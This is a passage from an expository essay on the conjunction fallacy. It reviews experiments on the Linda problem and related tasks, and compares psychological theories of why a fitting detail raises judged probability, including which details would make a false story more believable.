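Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is of little consequence for economics. The effect of payment is difficult to interpret, however, because they told only the paid students that there was a correct answer. That is a strong hint that the question is a puzzle and not a request for an opinion, so the students may have changed how they read it as well as how hard they tried. Discussion helped even without payment, though not as much as it would have if one person who saw the answer could always convince the others. (A small change to the sketch had a surprisingly large effect too. Without the word "single", the error rate among unpaid students working alone was 36%.)

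Across all the available studies, the effect of payment is much smaller. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments*, combined experiments with 3,276 participants and found that 45% answered correctly without money at stake and 55% with it, so nearly half still got the answer wrong when they had a reason to get it right. The size of the payment made no difference.

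### Judging how well a claim predicts the evidence

People may also reverse the question. They might judge how probable Linda's description would be if she were a bank teller, rather than how probable it is that she is a bank teller given the description. The conjunction can correctly be rated higher on this reversed question, because a feminist bank teller is more likely to have marched against nuclear power as a student than a bank teller picked at random.

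Tversky and Kahneman thought their tennis problem ruled out the possibility that people reverse the question and judge how probable the background is given the outcome. In that problem, the reversed question would be how probable it is that Björn Borg will reach the Wimbledon final, given that he loses the first set of the final but wins the match. That question makes no sense, because he can only win the final if he has reached it.

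That seems a little hasty. People also knew that Borg had won five titles in a row, and they may have asked themselves how well each outcome fits a player with that record. A comeback is better evidence of a great player than a lost first set is. Whether people respond to this kind of support concerns the cause of the fallacy as much as the wording of the question, and psychologists have since built a theory of the fallacy around confirmation.

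The tennis problem is better evidence against misreadings of "and". Tversky and Kahneman showed another 56 students possible results of the final, written as sequences of sets won and lost, and asked which statements each result matched. Almost all of them used the standard meanings. They counted "will lose the first set" as true whether Borg went on to win or lose the match, and they accepted "lose the first set but win the match" only when both parts were true. Different students had ranked the outcomes, so this result shows how students normally understand the words but can't establish how those who did the ranking understood them.

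### Percentages and counts

Asking for counts was the most effective change of wording. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a health survey of adult men in British Columbia and asked them to estimate how many of the men had had at least one heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had at least one. Some students answered in percentages. Others were told that the survey covered 100 men and answered with numbers of men. Some also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before estimating how many met both conditions.

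| Percentage of students who gave the higher figure to the conjunction | Percentages | Counts out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without estimating the number over 55 | 65% | 25% |
| After estimating the number over 55 | 31% | 11% |

The students who committed the fallacy weren't simply estimating the percentage of men over 55 who had had heart attacks, although thinking of that percentage may have raised their estimates. When Tversky and Kahneman asked a separate group for that percentage, the average answer was 59%, while the students who committed the fallacy gave the conjunction an average of 45%.

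Tversky and Kahneman explain the effect of counts by suggesting that a question about 100 men encourages people to imagine individuals and sort them into groups, which lets them see that the older men with heart attacks are some of the men with heart attacks. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute the effect to the meaning of the words, because "probability" has many senses while "how many" has only one. When they asked 20 students to paraphrase "frequency" in a version of the Linda problem, 54 of the 55 answers were mathematical, and none of the students committed the fallacy.

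They then tried to separate the effect of the word "probability" from the effect of mentioning a group of known size. When students read about 200 women who fitted Linda's description and estimated how many were bank tellers, feminists, or both, 13% committed the fallacy. When the problem described only Linda and asked about an unspecified number of women like her, 16% did. But when students read about the 200 women, learned that Linda was one of them, picked at random, and estimated the probability that she was a bank teller, 67% committed the fallacy. This suggests that the word matters more than the group.

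The heart attack survey is a problem for this explanation, however. Its question asked "what percentage of the men surveyed" and didn't use the word "probability". Hertwig and Gigerenzer class percentages as a mathematical meaning, yet 65% of the students got it wrong. More than half of those errors disappeared when students first estimated the number of men over 55, though this didn't change the meaning of the original question. Picturing one group inside the other seems to have helped. In the Linda problem, people may both understand "probability" differently and fail to picture one group inside the other. The response format may also matter, because people make fewer errors when they estimate numbers than when they rank statements, a difference Hertwig and Gigerenzer put at about 30 percentage points.

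### Preferring an informative answer

Even someone who understands every word might prefer the longer answer because it says more. Tversky and Kahneman considered this possibility themselves. A speaker who isn't sure of the truth has to balance the risk of being wrong against the risk of saying nothing useful. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may be more valuable than one of between 3% and 12%, though the wider one is more likely to come true. Their "maxim of value" advises speakers to choose the message with the highest expected value, meaning how informative it would be if true, weighted by the probability that it is true. If someone asks what Linda is up to these days, "she's a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" could well be the better reply.

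They did not think this explains the fallacy. First, they found it unlikely that people asked to rank statements by probability would rank them by informational value. Second, people also commit the fallacy when they estimate numbers and choose bets, and being informative earns nothing in a bet.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, revived the idea and gave it a formula. They begin with Latif, who has to choose between four law schools. Going by past students, the chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for New York University. If someone asks where Latif will go, "Yale" is a perfectly good guess. "Not Yale" would be a strange one, though it is much more likely to be true. So a good guess can't just be a probable one. Dorst and Mandelkern propose that people guess so as to get the best value from

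value = P × J^Q

where P is the probability that the answer is true, Q is the share of the possibilities that it rules out, and J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. When J is 1, only probability counts. As J rises, specific answers gain.

For Linda there are four possibilities, since she may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be a feminist. "Bank teller" rules out two of them and "feminist bank teller" rules out three. Suppose that the probability that she is a bank teller is 0.05, and that 90% of bank tellers like her are feminists:

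| Answer | Probability | Share ruled out | Value if J = 1 | Value if J = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank teller | 0.05 | 2/4 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| Feminist bank teller | 0.045 | 3/4 | 0.045 | 0.076 |

With J at 2, the feminist bank teller is the better guess. In general she wins whenever the probability that Linda is a feminist, if she is a bank teller, exceeds 1 divided by the fourth root of J. For J = 2 this threshold is 0.84. It doesn't take an extreme taste for information to reach it, considering that "Yale" beats "Yale or Harvard" only when J is above 10.25. (Neither answer about Linda is the best one available. "A feminist and not a bank teller" is equally informative and far more probable. The formula only explains why one of the two poor guesses looks better than the other.)

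This partly answers the first objection. Questions such as "What's most likely?" are an ordinary way of asking for a guess, so people get little practice in telling the two requests apart. The student who thought that Tversky and Kahneman had only asked for an opinion may have been describing this. Dorst and Mandelkern explain bets less well. They accept that betting on a conjunction is a mistake, and suggest that people act on their best guess.

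The theory predicts that the fallacy should become more common as the added claim becomes more probable given the first one. Tentori and Crupi found this in 2012 when they asked about Mark, a man who holds some of the 100 tickets in a lottery. As his number of tickets rose, more people thought he was likelier to be a scientist who would win the lottery than to be a scientist. The theory also predicts that an added claim should make a story more believable only if it bears on the question under discussion. In *The conjunction fallacy: confirmation or relevance?* (2025), Chung, Dorst, Mandelkern and Mascarenhas reworked earlier experiments so that the added claim fitted the topic better, without changing its probability or how strongly the evidence supported it. The fallacy became more common in both of their experiments.

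That is good evidence that relevance matters, but it doesn't establish the formula, since relevance could help a story in other ways. The formula also has competitors, such as the account of acceptable guesses in Linnemann and Azhar's *Better permissible guesses* (2024). Dorst and Mandelkern don't claim that informativeness is the whole explanation.

### When each person sees only one version

Many of these defences depend on people seeing the shorter and longer statements together. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins quotes a passage that calls a test in which separate groups each see one statement the "ultimate proof" of the fallacy. Someone who sees only "Linda is a bank teller" has no particular reason to assume that she isn't a feminist, because the statement isn't contrasted with one about a feminist bank teller.

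Tversky and Kahneman had three groups each rate how likely a filler statement was, and then one statement about Linda. The average rating was 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 4.5 for the feminist bank teller. The first two statements mean the same thing, so mentioning feminism made Linda's job seem more likely even though the statement didn't say she was a feminist.

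Hertwig and Gigerenzer correctly answer that "probability" is just as ambiguous when people see one statement as when they see two. They also warn against comparing separate groups, because people think of a different context for each statement. This worry is reasonable when people rate statements on a scale from 1 to 9, since two groups may use the same number to mean different things, but it is weaker when people are counting.

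One of their own experiments illustrates this. They asked how many of the 2,000 words in four pages of a novel would have seven letters and end in "-ing", and how many would have seven letters with "n" as the sixth. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind. Among 31 people who estimated both, only 26% gave the "-ing" words the higher number. But when separate groups made the estimates, the average was 425 for the "-ing" words and 212 for the larger class that contains them. The question doesn't describe anyone or mention probability. People can think of "-ing" words more easily, and nothing prompted the group estimating the larger class to notice that they had left these words out.

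Kahneman and Hertwig had meanwhile tried to settle their disagreement by running experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, describe this 2001 collaboration and repeat its main design with 1,032 people. Separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a given description. Hertwig suspected that people might take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean the two groups added together, as in "friends and colleagues". He expected that "bank tellers and are feminists" would prevent this and remove the effect. Kahneman expected the effect to remain. These are the average estimates:

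| | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001, first experiment | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, second experiment | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, third experiment | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021 replication | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

In 2001 the results favoured Kahneman in two experiments out of three. Hertwig's wording worked only in the second, which had no filler questions. It made no difference in the replication, which was much larger and also had no filler questions. Without that result, the average of 18.8 would not be hard to explain. Another group put the number of feminists at 58, so the average could have reached 18.8 if only about one person in five had added the two groups together.

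The collaboration also used a second character, James, the rebellious son of a musician and a painter. In the replication, people estimated that 18.4 out of 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists, so there was no conjunction error. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the description didn't make James seem enough like an artist, since people thought only 36 in 100 were artists. This explanation would fit Kahneman's view, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The conjunction error is therefore well established for Linda when people estimate counts, but doubtful for James.

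None of the four readings can fully excuse the error, at least in the Linda problem. People who see only one statement have no second one to suggest that "bank teller" excludes feminists. Asking "how many" leaves little room to think the question is about believability, and it isn't a question about how well a claim predicts Linda's description. Hearing "probable" as "believable" is still a good defence of people who rated one statement about her from 1 to 9, but not of people who were asked "how many".

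A preference for informative answers can still explain the fallacy in a weaker form, as a bias in people's probability estimates. Dorst and Mandelkern expect counts to reduce the effect, because "20 out of 100" is an equally complete answer whichever group people are counting. The same seems to apply to the forecasters who gave percentages for a break in diplomatic relations, with or without an invasion of Poland. Each forecaster judged one event and gave one number, and a higher number would not have been more informative. If the appeal of the fuller story raised that number, it did so by distorting the estimate. Tversky and Kahneman allowed for this when they rejected the maxim of value as an explanation, noting that an easily available answer to a related question can bias a judgment even when the person knows the two questions are different.

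## What makes a detail raise judged probability

Rewording the question weakens the effect of a fitting detail but doesn't remove it, so the detail itself must be changing people's estimates. Psychologists disagree about how. Some think a detail has to match a stereotype or explain an event, while others have theories in which almost any likely detail would raise the estimate. The answer determines what a storyteller has to invent to make a false story more believable.

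### Representativeness

Tversky and Kahneman think that people judge how probable an outcome is by how representative it is of a model, meaning how closely it corresponds to that model. The model may be a person, a coin or the world economy, and the outcome might be the person's marital status, a run of heads and tails, or the price of gold. The relation has a direction. A robin is representative of birds, but it would be odd to call birds representative of robins.

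Sometimes a detail fits because of a resemblance, as when Linda resembles the typical feminist. In other cases it fits because the person or thing described tends to produce it. A theft doesn't look like a bookkeeper, but it is representative of a bookkeeper whom we think inclined to steal.

Judging probability by representativeness often works because common things are usually representative too. For example, the typical summer day is warm and sunny, and so are most summer days. To show that representativeness and frequency can differ, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students which of two attributes was more representative of a class, and another group which was more common in it.

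| Class | More representative | More common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Female students at Stanford | Weighing 124 to 125 pounds (68% of students) | Weighing more than 135 pounds (78%) |
| Hollywood actresses | Having divorced more than four times (65%) | Voting Democratic (83%) |

The weights differ because a very specific outcome can be close to the average and still be rare. Multiple divorce, by contrast, seems representative of actresses because people think it is much more common among them than among other women, even though they know that few actresses have divorced several times. Tversky and Kahneman call such an attribute diagnostic.

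Representativeness also does not depend on whether one class includes another. A chicken is a poor example of a bird but a better example of an animal, although every bird is an animal. If people judge probability by representativeness, they can rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts.

The students answered sensibly when the question was about frequency, so the theory doesn't assume that people can't tell how common things are. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the match comes to mind automatically. When people estimate a probability, they may then use the match on purpose, start from it and adjust too little, or confuse it with probability.

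### Details that fit the person and details that explain the outcome

In the Linda problem, the added detail that she is a feminist fits the sketch of her, while working in a bank does not. Feminism and bank work have no particular connection to each other. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the sketch, the fallacy almost disappeared, so it must have come from the link between Linda and feminism.

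In other problems the detail is linked to the outcome instead, as the invasion of Poland was to the diplomatic break. Tversky and Kahneman tested this kind of link with a problem about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey of adult men. They asked 115 students whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The problem gave no description for the detail to fit, but 58% chose the conjunction.

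They then gave 90 students a version with a second man, Mr G., also picked at random. The students chose between "Mr F. has had a heart attack" and "Mr F. has had a heart attack and Mr G. is over 55". Each part of the conjunction was exactly as probable as before, but Mr G.'s age has no bearing on whether Mr F. has had a heart attack. The share who chose the conjunction fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks therefore accounts for about half of the errors, but it can't explain the rest.

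A strong link can even make a conjunction seem more probable than both of its parts. Peter, a college runner whose best time for the mile this season is 4 minutes 6 seconds, is about to race. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students to rank several outcomes, including these:

- He will run the mile in under 4 minutes.
- He will run the second half-mile in under 1 minute 55 seconds.
- He will run the second half-mile in under 1 minute 55 seconds and complete the mile in under 4 minutes.

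Of these students, 76% ranked the conjunction above at least one of its parts, and 48% ranked it above both. Each part seems unlikely for Peter, but a fast second half explains how he could beat 4 minutes. The students didn't ignore inclusion altogether, since none of them thought Peter was more likely to run the mile in under 4 minutes than in under 4 minutes 6 seconds.

Details that clash make a story seem less probable. People thought it quite likely that Bill, the lifeless accountant, was bored by music, yet they judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either part. Similarly, they thought a student was more likely to be in the top half of the class in both mathematics and physics, or in the bottom half in both, than in the top half in one and the bottom half in the other. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people don't judge the probability of a conjunction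 only by how likely each part seems, because the relation between the parts also matters.

### Weighted averaging

Several psychologists have nevertheless proposed that people do combine the two separate probabilities, but by averaging them instead of multiplying. In the version by Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues, which Costello and Watts describe, the less likely part counts for more:

estimate for "A and B" = w × (the lower probability) + (1 − w) × (the higher probability)

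where w is between 0.5 and 1. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, collected ratings that illustrate this. Their 80 participants gave Linda an average chance of 39.5% of being a bank teller, 70.3% of being a feminist, and 43.7% of being both. With w at 0.86, the formula gives 0.86 × 39.5 + 0.14 × 70.3, or about 43.8%.

Averaging also fits the results of the poker chip game. Any average of the two team members' chances, 0.25 and 0.75, lies between them, so people who average should overrate the team against a single player with a chance of 0.25 but not against one with 0.75. Most adults did this. Tversky and Kahneman accept that averaging may cause some errors, particularly when people already have the numbers. In the third study by Marshall and Meins, adults who thought aloud made fewer errors about Linda and similar characters but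 no fewer about the chips, which suggests that the two kinds of error don't have exactly the same cause.

The best evidence for averaging comes from experiments by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen in 1991, which Costello and Watts cite against representativeness. Some questions were about the eyes and hair of aliens on imaginary planets. People knew nothing about these aliens, so they had no stereotype to match, but they committed the fallacy as often as for Linda-type problems with equally probable parts. The rate was also as high for conjunctions about two different people, such as Linda being a feminist and Bill playing jazz.

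That last result seems to contradict the heart attack problem, where splitting the conjunction between two people halved the rate. One difference is that feminism still fits Linda's sketch when the other half of the sentence is about Bill, whereas Mr G.'s age is no longer connected to anything else in the problem. The result with the aliens is harder to explain this way.

But averaging predicts far too many errors. The average of two unequal numbers is always above the lower one, so people who average should commit the fallacy for every pair of claims they don't judge equally likely. Nilsson and colleagues add random variation, which sometimes pushes the estimate for the conjunction below the estimate for its less likely part. Costello and Watts point out that this still implies a fallacy rate of at least 50%, but in 1996 Fisk and Pidgeon found a rate of only 7% for one pair of unlikely claims.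 A pure average also can't be higher than both parts, yet 48% of the students judged the conjunction about the runner to be more likely than either part.

### Random noise

Costello and Watts have a theory in which people reason correctly but remember badly. To estimate how probable something is, people recall a sample of past cases and count how many included it. Each time, there is a small chance, d, that they misclassify the case. They correctly count a share (1 − d) × P(A) of the cases, and wrongly count a share d × (1 − P(A)) of them. Adding the two gives

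average estimate for A = (1 − 2d) × P(A) + d

This moves every estimate towards one half, so people overrate unlikely things and underrate likely ones.

Suppose again that Linda has a 0.05 probability of being a bank teller and a 0.045 probability of being a feminist bank teller. If d is 0.05, the average estimates are 0.095 and 0.0905, close enough that random variation will often make the estimate for the conjunction higher. But since the conjunction's average is still lower, this can't happen more than half the time, and the error rates for Linda and Bill are often much higher.

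Costello and Watts therefore assume that conjunctions are noisier, because deciding whether a remembered person was a feminist bank teller takes two judgments instead of one. They tested this on data from experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which people looked at sets of coloured shapes and estimated the chance of picking, say, a square or a red square. Estimates for combinations did vary more. Error rates of 0.05 for single features and 0.09 for combinations fit the data best. With these rates, the average estimate for the feminist bank teller rises to 0.82 × 0.045 + 0.09, or about 0.127. This is above the 0.095 for the bank teller, so a majority can now commit the fallacy.

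The theory also explains the heart attack problem. Men over 55 have more heart attacks, so the conjunction about Mr F. alone is more probable than the one about Mr F. and Mr G. Its probability is therefore closer to that of a heart attack alone, and the two are easier to confuse.

When Costello and Watts simulated Fisk and Pidgeon's experiment, the simulated fallacy rates correlated at 0.95 with the real ones. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they gave the program the observed fallacy rates and let it search for a suitable probability for each conjunction. The simulation also fitted poorly for the most important cases, the ten conjunctions that joined a likely claim to an unlikely one, as the Linda problem does. People's average estimates were higher than the simulated ones for all ten, in one case 0.42 compared with 0.22.

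### Confirmation

Both averaging and noise predict that a more probable detail will produce more errors, whatever the reason for its being probable. The rival idea is that a detail must also gain support from what people already know. Confirmation is how much a piece of evidence raises the probability of a claim, and two simple ways to measure it are

P(H given E) − P(H), and P(H given E) ÷ P(H)

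where H is the claim and E is the evidence. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, argued that people who commit the fallacy are usually making a sound judgment of confirmation. Their mistake is to give it as a judgment of probability.

For Linda, suppose that 6% of women her age are bank tellers and 1% are feminist bank tellers:

| | Before reading the sketch | After reading it | Difference | Ratio |
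| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank teller | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.83 |
| Feminist bank teller | 0.01 | 0.045 | +0.035 | 4.5 |

The sketch of Linda makes it much more probable than before that she is a feminist bank teller, and slightly less probable that she is a bank teller. The conjunction is still less probable than her being a bank teller, as it has to be.

Confirmation and probability usually go together, so *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Crupi and Russo, 2013) reports four studies designed to separate them. In one problem, O. has a degree in violin performance, and participants chose the most probable of three statements: that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. People thought O. more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, since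 almost everyone owns an umbrella. But a violin degree is evidence for giving lessons, not for owning an umbrella. Of those who committed the fallacy, 83% chose the statement with music lessons and 17% chose the one with the umbrella.

In a similar problem about someone from Switzerland, 79% of the fallacious answers added that the person could ski and only 21% that the person had a driving licence, although people thought the licence more likely. These results are strong evidence against averaging or noise as the main cause of the fallacy, because under both theories the umbrella and the licence should have been the more tempting additions. They don't prove that confirmation is the cause, since a well-confirmed detail also tends to be more relevant, and Chung and colleagues found that relevance increases errors even when confirmation stays the same.

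Tentori's later review, *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, presents confirmation as a more precise version of representativeness. Gigerenzer and others had complained that representativeness was too vague to predict when people would make mistakes. In 2001 Tenenbaum and Griffiths proposed measuring it by how much more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, which is also a standard measure of confirmation. This measure fits the example of the Hollywood actresses, because multiple divorce is good evidence that a woman is an actress even if most actresses have not divorced more than once.

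The review also describes an experiment suggesting that people are better at judging confirmation than probability. Researchers asked 200 students at University College London questions such as whether they could ski or liked cigars. From the answers they calculated, for example, the probability that a male student liked cigars, and how much knowing that the student was male changed that probability (the confirmation). Other students estimated both quantities for 56 such cases, twice, 7 to 10 days apart. Their judgments of confirmation were more accurate and consistent than their judgments of probability, and predicted the direction of their errors about probability.

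The sketch of Mr F. contains no useful evidence, so the account needs something more to cover the heart attack problem. Tentori and colleagues propose that the fallacy becomes more likely

- the less the background evidence supports the original claim,
- the more it supports the added detail, and
- the more the original claim supports the added detail.

Age and heart attacks support each other if they belong to the same man, but not if they belong to different men.

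Fisk and colleagues tested this proposal and found limited support for its central idea. Participants judged the probabilities in five problems, then marked on a scale how strongly one piece of information supported another. In the O., Linda and Bill problems, people who saw stronger support for the added detail were not significantly more likely to commit the fallacy. Weak support for the original claim did predict the fallacy, as the proposal requires. In the other two problems, which had no background sketch and included one about heart attacks, the link between support and the fallacy was significant in only one of two analyses.

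This is a weaker test than the umbrella test. Fisk and colleagues chose only details with good support, so they compared people who saw a lot of support with people who saw somewhat less. Confirmation may matter a great deal when only one of two details has support, even if it doesn't predict which readers will err over the same detail. The aliens remain a problem for the confirmation explanation, because people had no evidence about them that could confirm anything.

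### Coherence and explanation

Jönsson and Shogenji (2019), in *A unified account of the conjunction fallacy by coherence*, object that the account by Tentori and colleagues is strained, complex and untestable as it stands. They prefer a single measure for both kinds of problem. It is based on Shogenji's earlier measure, which gave the bookkeeper's story a score of about 75, but it corrects for the number of claims:

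coherence = (P(all the claims) ÷ product of their separate probabilities)^(1/(n − 1))

where n is the number of claims, including the background description. They expect the fallacy when adding the detail raises this score.

Mr F.'s background carries no information, so it can be left out of the fraction, but it still counts towards n. Suppose that 8% of men have had a heart attack, 30% are over 55, and 6% are both. The heart attack alone scores 1. Adding his age makes the fraction 0.06 ÷ (0.08 × 0.30) = 2.5. There are now three claims, counting the background, so the score is the square root of 2.5, about 1.58. If Mr G. is the one over 55, the score stays at 1. With the figures used above for Linda, and assuming 15% of women are feminists, adding "feminist" to "bank teller" raises the score from 0.83 to 2.24.

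However, under this formula an irrelevant detail, such as owning an umbrella, can also raise the score. If 95% of people own an umbrella, whatever their job, adding this to "Linda is a bank teller" raises the score from 0.83 to 0.91, because it dilutes the poor fit between Linda and the job. The account therefore predicts that almost any addition will slightly raise the score of a claim that fits badly.

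Trpin and Hartmann (2024), in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, show that this account is another version of the confirmation theory. Its formula compares how much the detail confirms everything else with how much the description confirms the original claim. They think both accounts fail when the claims form a chain. Suppose an egg has hatched. Which is more probable, that a hen sat on it, or that it was fertilised and a hen sat on it? They expect most people to choose the longer answer because it explains the hatching better. But in their model, once we know a hen sat on the egg, fertilisation makes no further difference to whether it hatches, so the hatching gives the added detail no extra support.

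Their alternative is that people ask how well a statement explains the evidence, or how well the evidence explains the statement. To measure this, they compare how well a set of claims fits together with how well it would fit if the thing to be explained had not happened:

explanatory power = (C − C′) ÷ (C + C′)

C is the coherence of the hypotheses with the evidence, and C′ is their coherence with the opposite of that evidence. Trpin and Hartmann measure coherence here by how much the claims overlap, compared with how much they would overlap if they were independent.

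Their calculations give the right result for Linda and for the runner. For Linda, they assume that women who fit the sketch are half as likely to be bank tellers as other women (10% against 20%) and six times as likely to be feminists (60% against 10%). The sketch then explains her being a feminist bank teller better than it explains her being a bank teller. But for the runner, they treat the description as a possible cause that would explain his time for the mile. A theory is hard to prove wrong if researchers can assign these roles differently in each problem.

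The egg problem also supports their account less than it first appears to. They assume that a hen sits on 80% of fertilised eggs and 20% of others, and that 80% of the eggs a hen sits on hatch, compared with 5% of the rest. If half of all eggs are fertilised, C is 2.55 and C′ is 0.28 for the hen alone, which gives an explanatory power of 0.80. With fertilisation added, C is 4.16 and C′ is 0.51, which gives 0.78, so their formula doesn't predict the fallacy here either. If only one egg in ten is fertilised, the formula does predict it, but by a tiny margin (0.914 against 0.911). Nobody had tested the egg problem on people when they proposed it. It is plausible that people prefer statements that explain things, but this formula doesn't yet capture that preference.

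### Quantum probability

The psychologist Jerome Busemeyer and his colleagues have used the mathematics of quantum theory, in which the order of questions can affect the answers, to model reasoning. Such models are meant only to describe how people reason, as Tull and Ozawa (2026) explain in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, and don't imply that the brain works by quantum physics.

In a simple two-dimensional version, a person's state of mind is an arrow of length 1, and each question is a line through the arrow's base. The probability of answering yes is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the line. After a yes, the arrow turns to lie along that line, and the person considers the next question from there.

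Suppose that the sketch of Linda leaves the arrow at 0°, with the line for "feminist" at 30° and the line for "bank teller" at 75°:

| What the person considers | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank teller | cos² 75° | 0.07 |
| Feminist, then bank teller | cos² 30° × cos² 45° = 0.75 × 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Bank teller, then feminist | cos² 75° × cos² 45° = 0.07 × 0.5 | 0.03 |

People find it hard to picture Linda as a bank teller from the sketch alone. Once they have thought of her as a feminist, a bank job seems less strange, because some feminists work in banks. The model produces the fallacy only if people consider feminism first, so its supporters assume that people start with the more likely claim.

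In this version, the conjunction can never be more probable than a yes to the first question, because the next step multiplies that probability by a number no greater than 1. This version therefore can't explain why 48% of the students ranked the conjunction about the runner above both of its parts.

Tull and Ozawa agree that the fallacy rules out the simplest classical models, in which answering a question leaves the state of mind unchanged. But they proved that a classical model can fit essentially any results from a series of decisions if each answer can change the state of mind. Such a model could explain, without quantum mathematics, how thinking about feminism might make Linda's bank job easier to accept. The useful part of the quantum theory may be the idea that a detail changes how people think about whatever comes next.

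### Naming one way that an event could happen

All these theories compare a conjunction with one of its parts. Support theory, which Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, starts from the observation that people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can bring different things to mind. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

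support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

The key assumption of support theory is that naming the ways an event could happen tends to increase its support. A flood in North America is caused either by an earthquake or by something else. According to the theory, the support for "a flood" can be less than the combined support for these two possibilities, because people don't think of every possible cause when they hear the general description.

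This allows a flood with one named cause to seem more likely than a flood from any cause. Suppose "a flood" has a support of 2 and "no such flood" has 98, so the judged probability is 2%. If mentioning a Californian earthquake brings to mind a possibility vivid enough to have a support of 3, and the alternative still has 98, the judged probability is about 3%. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study gave similar figures, 2.2% and 3.1%.

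People's overestimates of how many words end in "-ing" show how a detail might raise judged probability. When Tversky and Kahneman gave students 60 seconds to list seven-letter words ending in "-ing", they listed 6.4 on average. Students asked for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter averaged only 2.9, although every "-ing" word would have counted. The "-ing" ending gave students a way to search their memories that the "n" alone did not.

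Support theory explains judgments best when people see only one description, as the forecasters did with the diplomatic break. Someone comparing "a flood" with "a flood caused by an earthquake" has just read about the earthquake and could consider it when judging both. The theory also can't be used to predict how much support a description will have, so predicting which details will raise judged probability requires something else, such as representativeness or ease of recall.

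### Which details would strengthen a false story

To compare the theories, suppose the person accusing the bookkeeper can add only one detail. One option is that the bookkeeper was two months behind on the rent, which is true in 40% of all the shops and in 95% of those where the bookkeeper took the money. The other is that the bookkeeper owned an umbrella, which is true in 95% of the shops whether or not the bookkeeper took the money.

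| Theory | Details that should help most | Rent or umbrella? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representativeness | Those typical of the person, or a likely cause of the act | Rent |
| Weighted averaging | Any that seem likelier than the accusation, and the likelier the better | Umbrella |
| Random noise | Any that are almost certain if the accusation is true | Equal |
| Confirmation | Those that the known facts or the accusation make more likely | Rent |
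| Coherence | Those that fit the rest of the story better than it already fits together | Rent |
| Explanatory power | Those that help explain the evidence, or that it helps explain | Rent |
| Quantum probability | Likely ones that make the accusation easier to imagine | Rent |
| Support theory | Those naming a possibility that the listener would have missed | Rent |

The violin and Swiss problems come closest to testing this choice, and they favour the rent. Averaging and noise still matter, because something must explain the aliens and the 29% who judged Mr F.'s heart attack more likely when it was paired with Mr G.'s age. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of how number sense affects probability judgments, names both averaging and confirmation as causes of the fallacy. Harmless padding may therefore make a false story a little more believable, but a motive or a fitting habit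 should help it more.

In all of these theories, a detail can make a story more believable even if it is false or the listener hasn't checked it. Its effect depends on how well it fits what the listener already believes. Someone making up a story can choose details that fit, but the details also have to be consistent with one another, because people judge a story less probable when its parts conflict, as they did when Bill was described as both bored by music and a jazz player.

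Most of these experiments added only one detail, so the effect of a long list is less clear. On the noise theory, with the error rates from the coloured shapes, adding the rent alone would raise the average estimate only from 0.320 to 0.324. The story with all five details has a true probability of 0.23, and people would estimate it at about 0.28, which is too high but still below their estimate for the bare accusation. That estimate would be higher if longer stories produced more noise, but Costello and Watts don't specify how fast the noise grows. If people judge by fit or explanation instead, five details could raise judged probability much more than one does, provided each adds something the others have not already explained.

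## When detail is a good reason to believe

Finding a detailed story easier to believe can be reasonable rather than biased, because the details can indicate how much the person telling it knows. If one stranger tells you that the last train has gone, and another says that it left from platform 3 at 11.42, you may reasonably trust the second more, because someone guessing probably wouldn't have mentioned a platform.

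Some philosophers have used this idea to defend people who rank the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled it mathematically in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Hintikka argued in *A Fallacious Fallacy?* (2012) that these judgments need not be irrational. Cevolani, Crupi and Festa summarise the argument in *The whole truth about Linda*. If one person reports that Linda is a bank teller and another reports that she is a feminist bank teller, the first person may seem less reliable, given what we know about Linda. We could then rationally have less confidence in the first report than in the second, although the second claims more.

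### Sources that may be guessing

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either reliable or unreliable, and the listener doesn't know which. A reliable source makes a report if it is true and otherwise says nothing. An unreliable source ignores the truth and decides at random whether to make the report.

Suppose 8,000 people, half of them reliable, each know a different woman like Linda. As before, 5% of these women are bank tellers and 4.5% are feminist bank tellers. First, each person has the chance to report that the woman they know is a bank teller. The 4,000 reliable people make 200 such reports, all true. The 4,000 unreliable people make the report half the time, which gives 2,000 reports, of which 100 are true by luck. So of the 2,200 reports a listener might hear, 300 are true.

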